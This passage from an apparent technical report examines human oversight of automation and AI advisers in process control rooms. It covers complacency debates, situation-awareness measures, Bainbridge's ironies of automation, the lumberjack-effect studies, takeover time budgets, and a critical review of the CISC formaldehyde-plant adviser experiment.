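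The objection is a serious one for the 1993 experiment, which measured missed failures. The Berlin researchers went further by recording what the students looked at and comparing it with the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. But a complete check is not necessarily optimal, because the aid had been right every time so far and each click took time from the other tasks. The results therefore show that many students checked less than full verification required, but not that they checked too little.

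Another difficulty is that, in the 2008 data, the students who noticed the first missed fault and those who overlooked it did not differ significantly in how much they had checked beforehand. With so few students, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, but the result does not support the idea that those who overlooked the fault had been more complacent.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies the kind of calculation that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds the strategy with the lowest cost. When applied to earlier data, the model assigned a higher cost to the way people monitored constant, highly reliable automation, which is some evidence of complacency in the strict sense. But the best strategy in this model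 does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas p matters a great deal in the inequality above. Whether an operator is judged complacent can therefore depend on which costs the modeller includes.

A company can avoid part of this dispute by deciding in advance which recommendations operators need to check and giving them time to do so. An operator who regularly skips those checks then falls short of a known standard, and managers can ask why. Without such a standard, managers would be judging the operator after an accident by a rule that nobody had given him.

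### Does the word explain anything?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that complacency is a folk model, an everyday explanation presented as a scientific one. They object that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure, that no observation can prove it wrong, and that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover. They propose putting less weight on states of mind, which researchers can only infer, and studying the characteristics of people's performance.

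The charge that the term "complacency" is overextended is easy to support. Aerossurance describes a British review of accidents and near misses among railway track workers, in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, at 75 percent. In one near miss in 2015, at Bessacarr near Doncaster, a team walked back from its work site without having the line blocked to trains. They had already done the same walk that day without trouble. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor, but they had no automated system to over-trust. They resembled the Berlin students at most in that earlier success made a precaution seem unnecessary.

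The criticism that complacency is unfalsifiable holds when an investigator infers complacency from the accident. If the only evidence that an operator was complacent is that he missed a fault, complacency can't explain why he missed it. The criticism is much weaker when researchers measure checking separately from its outcome, because the results can then contradict the concept. The Berlin researchers could have found that people who checked less were no more likely to follow a false diagnosis, and for missed faults they did find no significant difference.

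Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had devised the four stages of automation, replied to the critics in 2008. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure each through behaviour, physiological signs and people's own ratings, and that each is distinct from performance. The reply is persuasive for trust, which rose in Berlin while checking stayed level. It is less persuasive for complacency, because calling an operator complacent also means judging how much checking would have been right, and measuring the operator alone cannot settle that.

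Dekker extended the criticism to Parasuraman and Manzey's model in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), which cites a much older warning that models of this type are circular. The criticism is fair if someone uses the model to explain an accident after the event, but less fair to the experiments, where researchers recorded what people looked at before the failure occurred.

In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones suggests replacing "complacency" with two terms, "risk perception" and "risk tolerance". An operator may not realise that the software could be wrong, or may realise it and accept the risk. Information about past errors helps in the first case but not much in the second. Both are still states of mind that an investigator has to infer, so Dekker and Hollnagel would probably not be satisfied.

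"Complacency" is a useful term for describing an operator's checking when someone has measured that checking against a stated standard, but it explains very little as the cause of an accident. An investigator who called the Toledo board operator complacent for shelving the tower's level alarms would not learn why the operator shelved them. The closed outlet and the alarm flood explain more, and a company can address both.

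### Training on failures

The best-supported remedy is to let operators experience the software's failures in training, which is much more effective than a warning. All the Berlin students heard that the aid could fail, but most of those who had not experienced failures in training overlooked the first fault it missed.

Training has to cover each kind of failure, because practice with one kind did not carry over to the other. Control room training should include at least an event that the software fails to report and a convincing but wrong diagnosis, and probably also a recommendation based on a faulty instrument.

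How long the benefit lasts is unknown. In the 2010 experiment it lasted for two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. An operator who receives three recommendations a shift would see 20 in about seven shifts, so a yearly exercise would go far beyond what the experiments covered. A company could start with frequent short exercises, measure how often operators catch the planted errors, and lengthen the interval only if that rate does not fall. These exercises belong in a simulator, because an operator in a running plant might act on the deliberately false advice.

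### Required checks and reliability displays

A company can also require a check before anyone acts on certain recommendations. This makes the time for checking part of the job and protects operators from pressure to hurry. Checking three recommendations a shift, at four minutes each, would take only 12 minutes. Operators may not have four minutes during an alarm flood, so they also need a safe action they can take without the software's advice.

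Among the Berlin students in 2010, a required check might have helped the six who had not looked at all the readings, but not the five who had opened them all and still followed the false diagnosis. A tick box would probably add to the second group. It would be better to have operators write down the independent reading and what it implies about the diagnosis, because they can't do that without taking the reading in. Even this can become routine, so the company would also have to test it with planted errors.

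Reliability displays show operators how often the adviser has been correct, but an accurate display of "99.5 percent correct" gives an operator good reason to check less. An average can also hide bad periods, just as an average alarm rate can hide alarm floods. Suppose an adviser makes 960 recommendations during steady running, of which 1 is wrong, and 40 during start-ups, of which 4 are wrong. It is wrong once in 200 recommendations overall, but once in 10 during start-ups.

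With separate figures for each plant state, operators would know when to be careful. The 1993 experiment gives some reason for optimism, since people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. But four errors in 40 start-up recommendations are too few for a precise estimate, and the display should make that clear. The display also can't warn of a failure that has never happened. Designers sometimes add explanations to the advice, but an explanation based on a faulty reading can be as wrong as the diagnosis.

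These measures all add to the operator's work, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored very well when they had nothing else to do. Control room operators can't be freed from all other work, but a company can reduce it at the times when the advice is least reliable, for example by adding a second board operator during start-ups. Using AI to give each operator more equipment to supervise would increase the competing work.

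## Situation awareness and the ability to take over

Operators who reject the software's advice, or whose AI controller has just switched itself off, have to run the process themselves. They need to know what the plant is doing at that moment and have the skill to control it.

### Three levels of awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what the process is doing, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, the American researcher who developed this definition, treats the three parts as levels, each building on the one before. Suppose the nitrogen valve on the methanol tank has stuck, and after six minutes the pressure has fallen from 20 to 14 millibars:

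| Level | What an aware operator knows at the tank | What the Toledo control room lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The pressure is 14 millibars and falling, and no nitrogen is flowing | Nobody knew that the field crew had opened the drum to the air |
| Comprehension | The valve is stuck, and the tank is losing its protection against air | The operators took the liquid in the drum for amine solution, but it was naphtha |
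| Projection | The alarm will sound in 4 minutes, and air will enter in 16 | The operators did not expect the gas plant to overflow into the fuel gas drum |

The definition of situation awareness refers to the operator's awareness of the process itself. The board operator at Texas City read the number on his screen correctly but did not know the actual level in the tower.

Awareness also differs from general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know a tank's design well and still not know that its valve stuck six minutes ago. Bainbridge (1983) described this in *Ironies of Automation*, before "situation awareness" became the usual term. She argued that operators keep in mind the results of their predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. Building this picture takes time, so operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel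 for what it was doing.

Johnsen and Park cite an analysis in which failures of perception contributed to 13 of 23 accidents involving offshore supply ships. They attribute these failures to poor interfaces or insufficient training. Like "complacency", "loss of situation awareness" is easily used as a circular explanation in accident investigations. Johnsen and Park want investigators to ask instead what in the design kept the operator from seeing the problem, and whether the operator had enough time.

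### How researchers measure awareness

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant questions. For the methanol tank, the questions might be whether nitrogen is flowing, why the pressure is falling and what it will be in five minutes. The score is the share of answers that match the state of the simulation.

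The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The experimenter asks one question at a time, often by telephone, and records how quickly and accurately the operator answers. An operator who knows where to find a number gets credit even without having memorised it.

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves after the task. The short version asks for three ratings from 1 to 7: the demand on their attention (D), the attention they could supply (S) and their understanding (U). The score is

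SA = U − (D − S)

Suppose one operator accepts a wrong diagnosis and finds the situation simple. He rates his understanding at 6, the demand at 2 and his supply of attention at 5, for a SART score of 9. His colleague has noticed that the nitrogen flow contradicts the diagnosis and is struggling to explain it. He rates the same three items at 3, 6 and 6, for a score of 3. The better-informed operator scores lower because SART depends partly on confidence and workload.

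The three methods can therefore rank the same people differently:

| Method | An operator who looks up each number when he needs it | An operator who confidently believes a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | May score badly, because the screens are blank | Gives wrong answers about the cause |
| SPAM | Scores well if he finds the number quickly | Answers quickly but wrongly |
| SART | Depends on how he judges himself | Is likely to score well |

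Measuring situation awareness can also change it. A SAGAT freeze interrupts the work, and a SPAM question about the nitrogen flow may lead the operator to look at it for the first time. It makes sense to use more than one method, as Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues did in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), which combined SPAM questions with SART in a simulated chemical plant. If the scores disagree, researchers should report the disagreement rather than just average the scores.

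### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's paper is mainly about process plants, and much of the later research on automation starts from it. Her central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance. The operator keeps the rest, including monitoring the automation and taking over when it cannot cope.
2. The process is usually behaving abnormally when he has to take over, so he needs more skill than in routine control.
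3. People acquire that skill by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they lose it if they stop.
4. Automation takes away the routine control that gave operators this practice and kept them up to date on the state of the plant.
5. So the better the automation works, the less prepared operators are for the cases it leaves to them, unless they get practice in some other way.

The third premise covers two kinds of skill, manual control and diagnosis. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct too much and make it oscillate. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may be a beginner again when taking over. If the process then oscillates, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is faulty equipment or their own adjustments. Diagnosis requires knowledge that people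 recall less easily the less often they use it. Bainbridge also feared that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned through manual control, and that the next generation would not have this experience.

Leaving the final action to a person may not preserve diagnostic skill. Bainbridge thought that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and less coherently than those who work out the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. This argument has become more pressing with products meant to let less experienced operators run a plant like veterans.

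An operator who monitors a process instead of controlling it still has a difficult job. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious basis for judging whether a particular decision by the computer is right.

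The premise that operators lose practice is the easiest to dispute because, as Bainbridge accepts, operators on a unit with frequent disturbances still get plenty of it. Her conclusion applies most strongly to units that almost never need intervention, and she suggests that these may need the greatest investment in training.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers have turned part of this argument into the testable prediction that a higher degree of automation should improve performance while the automation works but worsen it when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens, one of the psychologists who devised the four stages of automation, calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

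The main evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, which Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They ranked the degrees of automation in each of 18 experiments and compared this order with the order of the results, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If an experiment compares three degrees of automation and performance improves at each step, all three pairs are in the same order and τ is 1. If one pair goes the other way, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Tied results need a small correction. The averages supported the prediction:

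| Measure | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence that automation is beneficial is stronger than the evidence that it reduces situation awareness. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found that it declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The researchers also counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor awareness, so this part of the result overlaps with automation bias.

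Their most useful finding for designers concerned the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. At the methanol tank, software crosses this boundary when it goes from forecasting the alarm to recommending the bypass. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of the boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin researchers whose experiments on automation bias used engineering students. The boundary is plausible, but two experiments from one laboratory are too few to support a design rule.

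### Experiments with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, mostly on tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only one of the other four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect among air traffic controllers. This is a good reason to doubt that the meta-analysis applies to control rooms, though one null result doesn't show that the effect is absent there.

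*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system supported the procedures at one of four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was fully manual work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, while workload and performance when the automation failed did not change detectably. The lumberjack effect predicts that both awareness and performance during failures should decline as automation increases.

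*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) discusses this result alongside three other simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a reactor from a cold start to 50 percent power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers identified 17 cases in which operators had probably lost touch with the process. After experts reviewed these cases, the researchers concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, the account of that experiment describes the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

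The remaining study showed how hard it can be to measure the degree of automation of a whole plant. The researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios from 1998 by the number of automatic devices at work, how long they ran and how often operators took over from them manually. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. The lumberjack effect is difficult to test, let alone use, if nobody can say which of two situations is more automated.

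### Why the results differ

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment had tested a different kind of failure. A valve did not close while the crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system, but the computer system guiding them through the procedure kept working. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the computer system to disappear or give a wrong instruction.

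If the methanol tank's nitrogen valve sticks, more automation should help the operator when the AI adviser correctly identifies the fault, but may leave him worse off when the adviser wrongly identifies the transmitter as the cause or shuts down halfway through the upset. The nuclear result resembles the helpful case, while the meta-analysis is about the harmful one. The two findings could therefore both be true, and a control room has to prepare for both wrong advice and the loss of the adviser.

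The way the nuclear researchers measured awareness could also explain part of the difference. They asked operators how important various measurements were in the current state of the plant. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. With SAGAT, the researchers would have asked for the position. The observed rise was also borderline significant (p = 0.05), though Jamieson and Skraaning classify the effect as large. When the operators rated their own difficulties, they reported more problems with higher automation, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight because the problems did not appear in measured performance.

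The study also had only eight crews for each condition. Suppose that more automation really does slow the response of three crews out of four. In a simple test that counts only whether each crew was slower or faster, all eight would have to change in the same direction for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The chance that all eight are slower is 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent. The researchers used a more sensitive test that takes into account the size of each difference, but with eight crews it could still miss an effect of practical importance.

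The participants and their tasks also differed. Licensed operators have years of training and work in crews, so one can follow the procedure while another watches the plant. Automating some steps of a complex procedure may still leave them plenty to do, whereas a student whose only task is automated may have little reason to stay involved. Both explanations are plausible, but the nuclear experiment can't separate them from the difference in what failed. Testing licensed crews with a procedure system that sometimes gives a wrong instruction could do so.

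Even where the lumberjack effect holds, more automation can be safer overall. Suppose a unit has 100 disturbances a year, and well-practised operators mishandle 2 of them. An AI controller handles 95 and leaves 5 to operators who have lost practice and mishandle 1 of them. The plant then has one mishandled disturbance a year instead of two. But if those two would have wasted some product and the one causes a fire, the plant is worse off. A company therefore needs to compare the severity of mishandled disturbances as well as their number.

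### A time budget for taking over

Whether an operator can take over also depends on how much time he has. The time to spare is

time from warning to harm − (time to notice + diagnose + act + process response)

At the methanol tank, the low-pressure alarm sounds 12 minutes before air enters. Suppose the operator notices the alarm within a minute and waits 5 minutes for a reading from the local gauge. Opening the bypass takes 2 minutes, and the pressure stops falling a minute later. He has 3 minutes to spare. The table varies these invented numbers, all in minutes:

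| Situation | Warning to harm | Notice | Diagnose | Act | Process response | To spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a quiet shift | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alarm during an alarm flood | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Alarm after weeks of closed-loop AI control | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| AI forecast at 18 millibars | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

The seven minutes to notice an alarm during an alarm flood match the delay before the radio call at Toledo. The diagnosis time is longer after weeks of AI control to allow for the operator first having to find out what the AI has been doing. An early forecast gives the operator far more extra time here than working faster could, provided the forecast is correct and the operator notices it.

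Johnsen and Park allow an operator 10 minutes to notice, understand and act, which would leave one minute to spare after the alarm at the methanol tank. They derive the figure from EEMUA 191, the alarm guide, which specifies that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every 10 minutes. The figure is a workload limit, not a measured takeover time. It is a sensible starting point when a company has no measurements of its own, but the share of operators who would need longer for a particular fault might be half or almost none.

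The other cases Johnsen and Park cite suggest that the time can vary widely. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, the pilots took about two minutes to decide what to do and landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park consider this an exceptional minimum, since the pilots were very experienced and had an excellent cockpit layout. The automatic radar that helps ships avoid collisions takes one to three minutes just to identify a problem. The operators at Toledo needed 54 minutes to trace the naphtha. Johnsen and Park conclude that nobody should blame operators who had less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation.

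The guideline does not include the time the process takes to respond. At Toledo, a change in the crude feed took about 40 minutes to reach the tower, so an operator who corrected the change in 10 minutes would still have had to deal with the feed already on its way. A company has to add this delay for each hazard.

Some failures, such as the two-minute surge in the Toledo naphtha drum, happen too fast for an operator to take over. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap, and manual shutdown only if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure takes only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, she says, the company should not build the process.

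Automation can also hide a developing fault until operators have little time to respond. For example, if a heat exchanger slowly fouls, the AI may open the steam valve a little further each day. The temperature stays correct until the valve is fully open, then starts to fall because the valve can't open any further. Bainbridge calls this camouflage and recommends that the automation report unusual movements as well as deviations. An alarm when the steam valve passes 80 percent open could give operators days to arrange cleaning. NASA slides on automation similarly recommend transparency, which means making the automation's state visible, to reduce problems when it fails.

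### Keeping skills in use

The most direct way to preserve manual skill is to use it. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At one automated plant she knew, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connects this with how much skill matters to people's sense of their work and with the confidence they get from knowing they can take over.

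Periods of manual control can add only modestly to costs. With the 40 percent saving reported at Yokkaichi, a column that uses 100 units of steam an hour under manual control uses 60 under the AI, or 720 in a 12-hour shift. One hour of manual control raises the total to 760, an increase of about 6 percent. If operators did this only on every fifth shift, steam use would rise by about 1 percent overall. They would then have recent practice with the column's two valves, which they would have to take over in an emergency.

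An hour of manual control during steady operation keeps operators familiar with how the column responds, but it prepares them poorly for an upset because they don't have to find a fault and they know in advance when they will take over. They need a simulator to practise finding faults and taking over unexpectedly. Practising manual control may also be unsafe on units where a small mistake has serious consequences.

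Bainbridge considers a very simple simulator adequate for teaching how a process behaves, so not every simulator has to be expensive. Operators need a dynamic simulation to learn to recognise faults that appear as changes over time, and a highly realistic one to practise fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general strategies and giving trainees problems whose cause the trainer knows but they don't. Training operators only to follow procedures would be a mistake, because the company keeps them in the control room to handle cases that no procedure covers.

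How a company uses the simulator matters more than how impressive it is, as the US National Academies stressed in a study of maritime training. For a unit with AI, a useful exercise would be to switch the AI off partway through an upset and have the crew continue without it. Other exercises could leave the AI running with a failed sensor, or have the crew restart the unit by hand. Instructors can time how long each crew takes to notice, diagnose and act, then use these times in the time budget instead of the 10-minute guideline. The plan should use the slower crews' times, because an average would leave about half the crews short of time.

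The times can also help a company decide how often crews should practise. Bainbridge gives no figure for how quickly skills fade, and the rate probably differs between moving a valve smoothly and diagnosing a rare fault. A company could test crews one, three and six months after training. If their diagnosis time at the methanol tank rises from 5 minutes to 9 within six months, they no longer have time to take over and need to practise more often.

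## An AI adviser tested in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The most direct test of whether an AI adviser helps people in a process control room comes from Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC), an EU-funded research project. Its researchers built an AI adviser for a simulated formaldehyde plant and compared people who had it with people who had only on-screen procedures. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) describe the adviser and the main results in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, and point out that earlier tests of similar aids for nuclear operators had measured speed and workload but not situation awareness.

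### How the adviser works

The plant makes formaldehyde by partly oxidising methanol with air. It begins with a methanol tank much like the one in the earlier examples.

The main part of the adviser is an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with possible actions and the costs of their outcomes added. It first looks for readings that don't fit together, using the measure

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …)]

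Each e is a reading. The top of the fraction is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they would occur together under the model. A result above zero means the combination is suspicious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90 percent of the time and the flow is very low 5 percent of the time, mostly in manual mode. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5 percent of the time, but in the model they coincide only 0.2 percent of the time. The ratio is 22.5 and its natural logarithm is 3.1, so the software flags a conflict. It then searches for a fault that would explain the readings. Suppose the controller is broken 0.2 percent of the time, and a broken controller always causes a very low flow. Adding this fault to the formula gives 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.002 / 0.0018, or 0.05, whose logarithm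 is −3.0. This resolves the conflict, so the software reports a broken controller.

The diagram then compares actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε)

Here a is an action, h is a possible state of the plant, ε is the evidence and U is the value of the outcome. For each action, the software sums over all possible states, and it recommends the action with the highest total.

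In the example, the evidence indicates a 90 percent chance that the controller is broken. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If leaving a broken controller in automatic mode would certainly cost that much, automatic mode has an expected utility of −$900,000. If manual control costs $2,000 in extra work and nitrogen, its expected utility is −$2,000, so the software recommends it. The software would still recommend manual control if the chance of a broken controller were only 1 percent, because automatic mode would have an expected utility of −$10,000. An operator should therefore not take a recommendation to mean that the fault is probable.

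The diagram uses the gas law to forecast the pressure for the next ten minutes, in one-minute steps. It divides each quantity into intervals and stores the probability of every combination in a table. The table has 1,000 entries with 10 intervals each for the mass of nitrogen, the gas volume and the pressure, and 8,000 entries with 20 intervals each, so finer intervals soon make the calculation slow.

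The diagram can therefore recommend only a range, and a reinforcement-learning agent proposes an exact value. The agent's reward is

r = −Σ |measurement − set point|

so it learns to keep the process close to its targets. Separate agents handle different abnormal situations, and each starts only when the diagram detects its situation. The screen shows the agent's value only if it lies within the diagram's interval.

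In the nitrogen case, the automatic flow should be about 4 m³/h but has dropped. The diagram identifies a control failure and recommends manual mode with a flow of 4 to 7 m³/h. The operator sees the agent's proposal of 5.6 m³/h because it falls within this range. If the agent had proposed 8 m³/h, the operator would have seen only the range.

This check blocks extreme values from an agent whose reasoning nobody can inspect. But it accepts any value inside the interval, and the interval depends on the diagram identifying the right fault. A flow meter stuck near zero could produce the same conflict. The tank faults the researchers describe are in the control system and the nitrogen supply, so the software could well attribute the conflict to one of those and recommend a flow for a fault that doesn't exist.

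### The experiment

The simulator had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Participants worked with an overview of the plant, diagrams of its sections and a support screen with the alarm list and procedures. One group of 23 had only these displays, while a second group of 25 also had the adviser, which showed its diagnosis and a short list of steps in a box on the support screen. The second group had to acknowledge the advice and carry it out by hand, which corresponds to level 4 on the ten-level scale.

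Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering. They had about an hour of training, then worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, set out the goals:

| Scenario | Fault | Main task | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic pressure control in the methanol tank fails | Set the nitrogen flow by hand | Keep a pressure switch from activating within 7 minutes of the first alarm |
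| 2 | The main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump meanwhile | Keep the tank from collapsing |
| 3 | Temperature control fails in the heat recovery section | Call the supervisor, who sends a field operator, and control the reactor temperature during an alarm flood | Keep the reactor from overheating |

Everyone completed the scenarios in this order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the third scenario as well as its difficulty.

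The researchers built the adviser for these particular faults. They considered a model of the whole plant infeasible within the project, so they made a separate, smaller one for the third scenario. In the second scenario, the adviser first attributed the fault to the controller, then identified the failed supply when it checked again ten seconds later. But the experiment tested how people use mostly good advice. It did not include a lasting, convincing misdiagnosis like the one that 74 percent of the Berlin students followed in 2008.

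### Faster responses to the two easier faults

Reaction time is how long participants took to switch the affected control to manual. In the first two scenarios, response time is how long they took to complete the main correction, either setting the nitrogen flow or switching to the backup. The table gives averages for 21 people in each group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the adviser had no effect, and the researchers counted values below 0.05 as significant.

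| Scenario and measure | Without adviser | With adviser | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reaction time | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| 1, response time | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| 2, reaction time | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| 2, response time | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| 3, reaction time | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| 3, response time | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The adviser clearly helped people start sooner in the first two scenarios. In the first, participants with the adviser switched to manual 169 seconds sooner on average but finished setting the flow only 80 seconds sooner, and the second difference was not significant. They took about 152 seconds between the two steps, compared with 63 seconds for the other group. They may have been adjusting the flow repeatedly as the advice changed, or checking the advice against the procedure, but it is impossible to tell which from the averages.

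Mietkiewicz and colleagues also graded overall performance by how quickly participants cleared the low-pressure alarm. They rated the fastest quarter "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor". On this measure, the group with the adviser did better in the first scenario (p below 0.01) and probably in the second (p = 0.05), but not in the third (p = 1.00). Because the grades are relative, a participant rated "poor" may still have saved the tank.

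The third scenario is the most important for judging whether AI can help in an alarm flood, but its response time is the hardest to interpret. The researchers treat a shorter time as better. However, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the experiment, defines this measure as survival time, meaning how long a participant kept the reactor from shutting down or overheating, so a longer time is better. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, the group with the adviser lasted 108 seconds less. The difference was not significant under either interpretation, so the experiment provides no good evidence that the adviser helped or harmed people in the hardest scenario.

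### Workload and stress

After each scenario, participants rated their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. The group with the adviser reported significantly less frustration (p = 0.04 in one test and 0.02 in another), but total workload did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59).

If the six ratings were independent and the adviser affected none of them, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The adviser could plausibly have reduced frustration, since it spared people some searching, but this result alone is weak evidence that it did.

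The researchers nevertheless conclude that the adviser reduced workload, and cite a lower heart rate as further support. Smartwatch data were available for only 14 people without the adviser and 17 with it, and the difference in heart rate was borderline in one test (p = 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.09). The researchers also did not correct for differences in people's normal heart rates, which matters a great deal in groups this small.

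### Did the adviser reduce awareness?

Participants' own SART ratings of their situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. On SPAM, which measures it with questions during the task, the group with the adviser scored significantly lower. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this group relied too much on the adviser, while those who worked through the full procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

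The difficulty is that the two groups did not get the same test. Amazu and colleagues, in their comparison of interfaces, list the questions:

| What the question tested | Without adviser | With adviser | Result with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of two alarms to check first, and why | What the adviser's message was about | Significantly lower |
| Understanding | Why the alarm was active and what they intended to do | What the suggestion was, and whether the action and the reason for it were clear | No significant difference |
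| Projection | What their action would change in the plant, and why | The same question | Significantly lower |

The researchers scored each spoken answer from 1 to 5. An operator could ignore the adviser's message and still understand the plant, so a low score for describing the message does not imply a low score for knowing which alarm matters.

The projection question is better evidence because its wording was the same for everyone, but its timing differed between groups. According to Amazu and colleagues' description of the data, the researchers questioned the adviser group right after specific actions, and the other groups mostly at minutes 6, 8 and 12. Someone who has just moved a valve has to predict the effect, whereas someone questioned a few minutes later may already have seen it on the trend. The scorers could also tell which group each answer came from.

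A loss of awareness is therefore plausible but not established. It would fit Bainbridge's argument that people who follow a computer's advice get less practice in thinking. It would also contrast with the nuclear experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning, in which licensed crews became more aware as the degree of automation rose. Differences in the participants, the kind of automation or the questions asked could explain that contrast.

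### Where the two papers disagree

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same experiment and reached partly different conclusions. Some of their conclusions also contradict their own results:

| Question | Mietkiewicz and colleagues | Results of Abbas and colleagues | Conclusions of Abbas and colleagues |
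|---|---|---|---|
| Did the adviser change awareness? | Lower on SPAM, no significant difference on SART | Lower on both | Higher in the abstract and conclusion, lower in the discussion |
| Which group performed better overall? | The adviser group in the first two scenarios, neither in the third | The group without the adviser | The adviser group, in the discussion |
| Did workload fall? | Less frustration, no significant difference in the total | Lower | Lower |
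| How many people took part? | 48 | 47, but in groups of 23 and 25 | Not restated |

The researchers' own figures contradict what the second paper's abstract says about awareness. Wherever either set of results shows a difference, awareness is lower, but someone who read only the abstract would think it was higher.

The disagreement on overall performance is harder to resolve. Abbas and colleagues rescaled each measure from 0 to 1, then averaged each person's three scenarios, so a benefit in the easy scenarios could cancel out a loss in the hard one. They also compared the groups on a chart without significance tests. They may also have given "poor" a higher number than "optimal", so that a higher score meant worse performance. That would remove the contradiction, but they do not explain the coding.

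Recovery of the plant and the severity of the consequences were nearly the same in the groups with and without the adviser. This is the most useful result in the two papers, but it gets little attention in either one's conclusions. The adviser made people faster but did not clearly make the plant safer, perhaps because most people without it also had enough time in the easier scenarios. It might help more in a plant where operators have less time to respond.

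The best-supported finding is that students with an adviser built for two simple faults began the right response about three minutes sooner. The experiment does not show that the adviser reduces total workload, prevents accidents or helps during an alarm flood. Nor does it show how experienced operators, who know their plant, would use the adviser. They might need it less, but they might also notice sooner when its advice makes no sense.

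### What participants did with the advice

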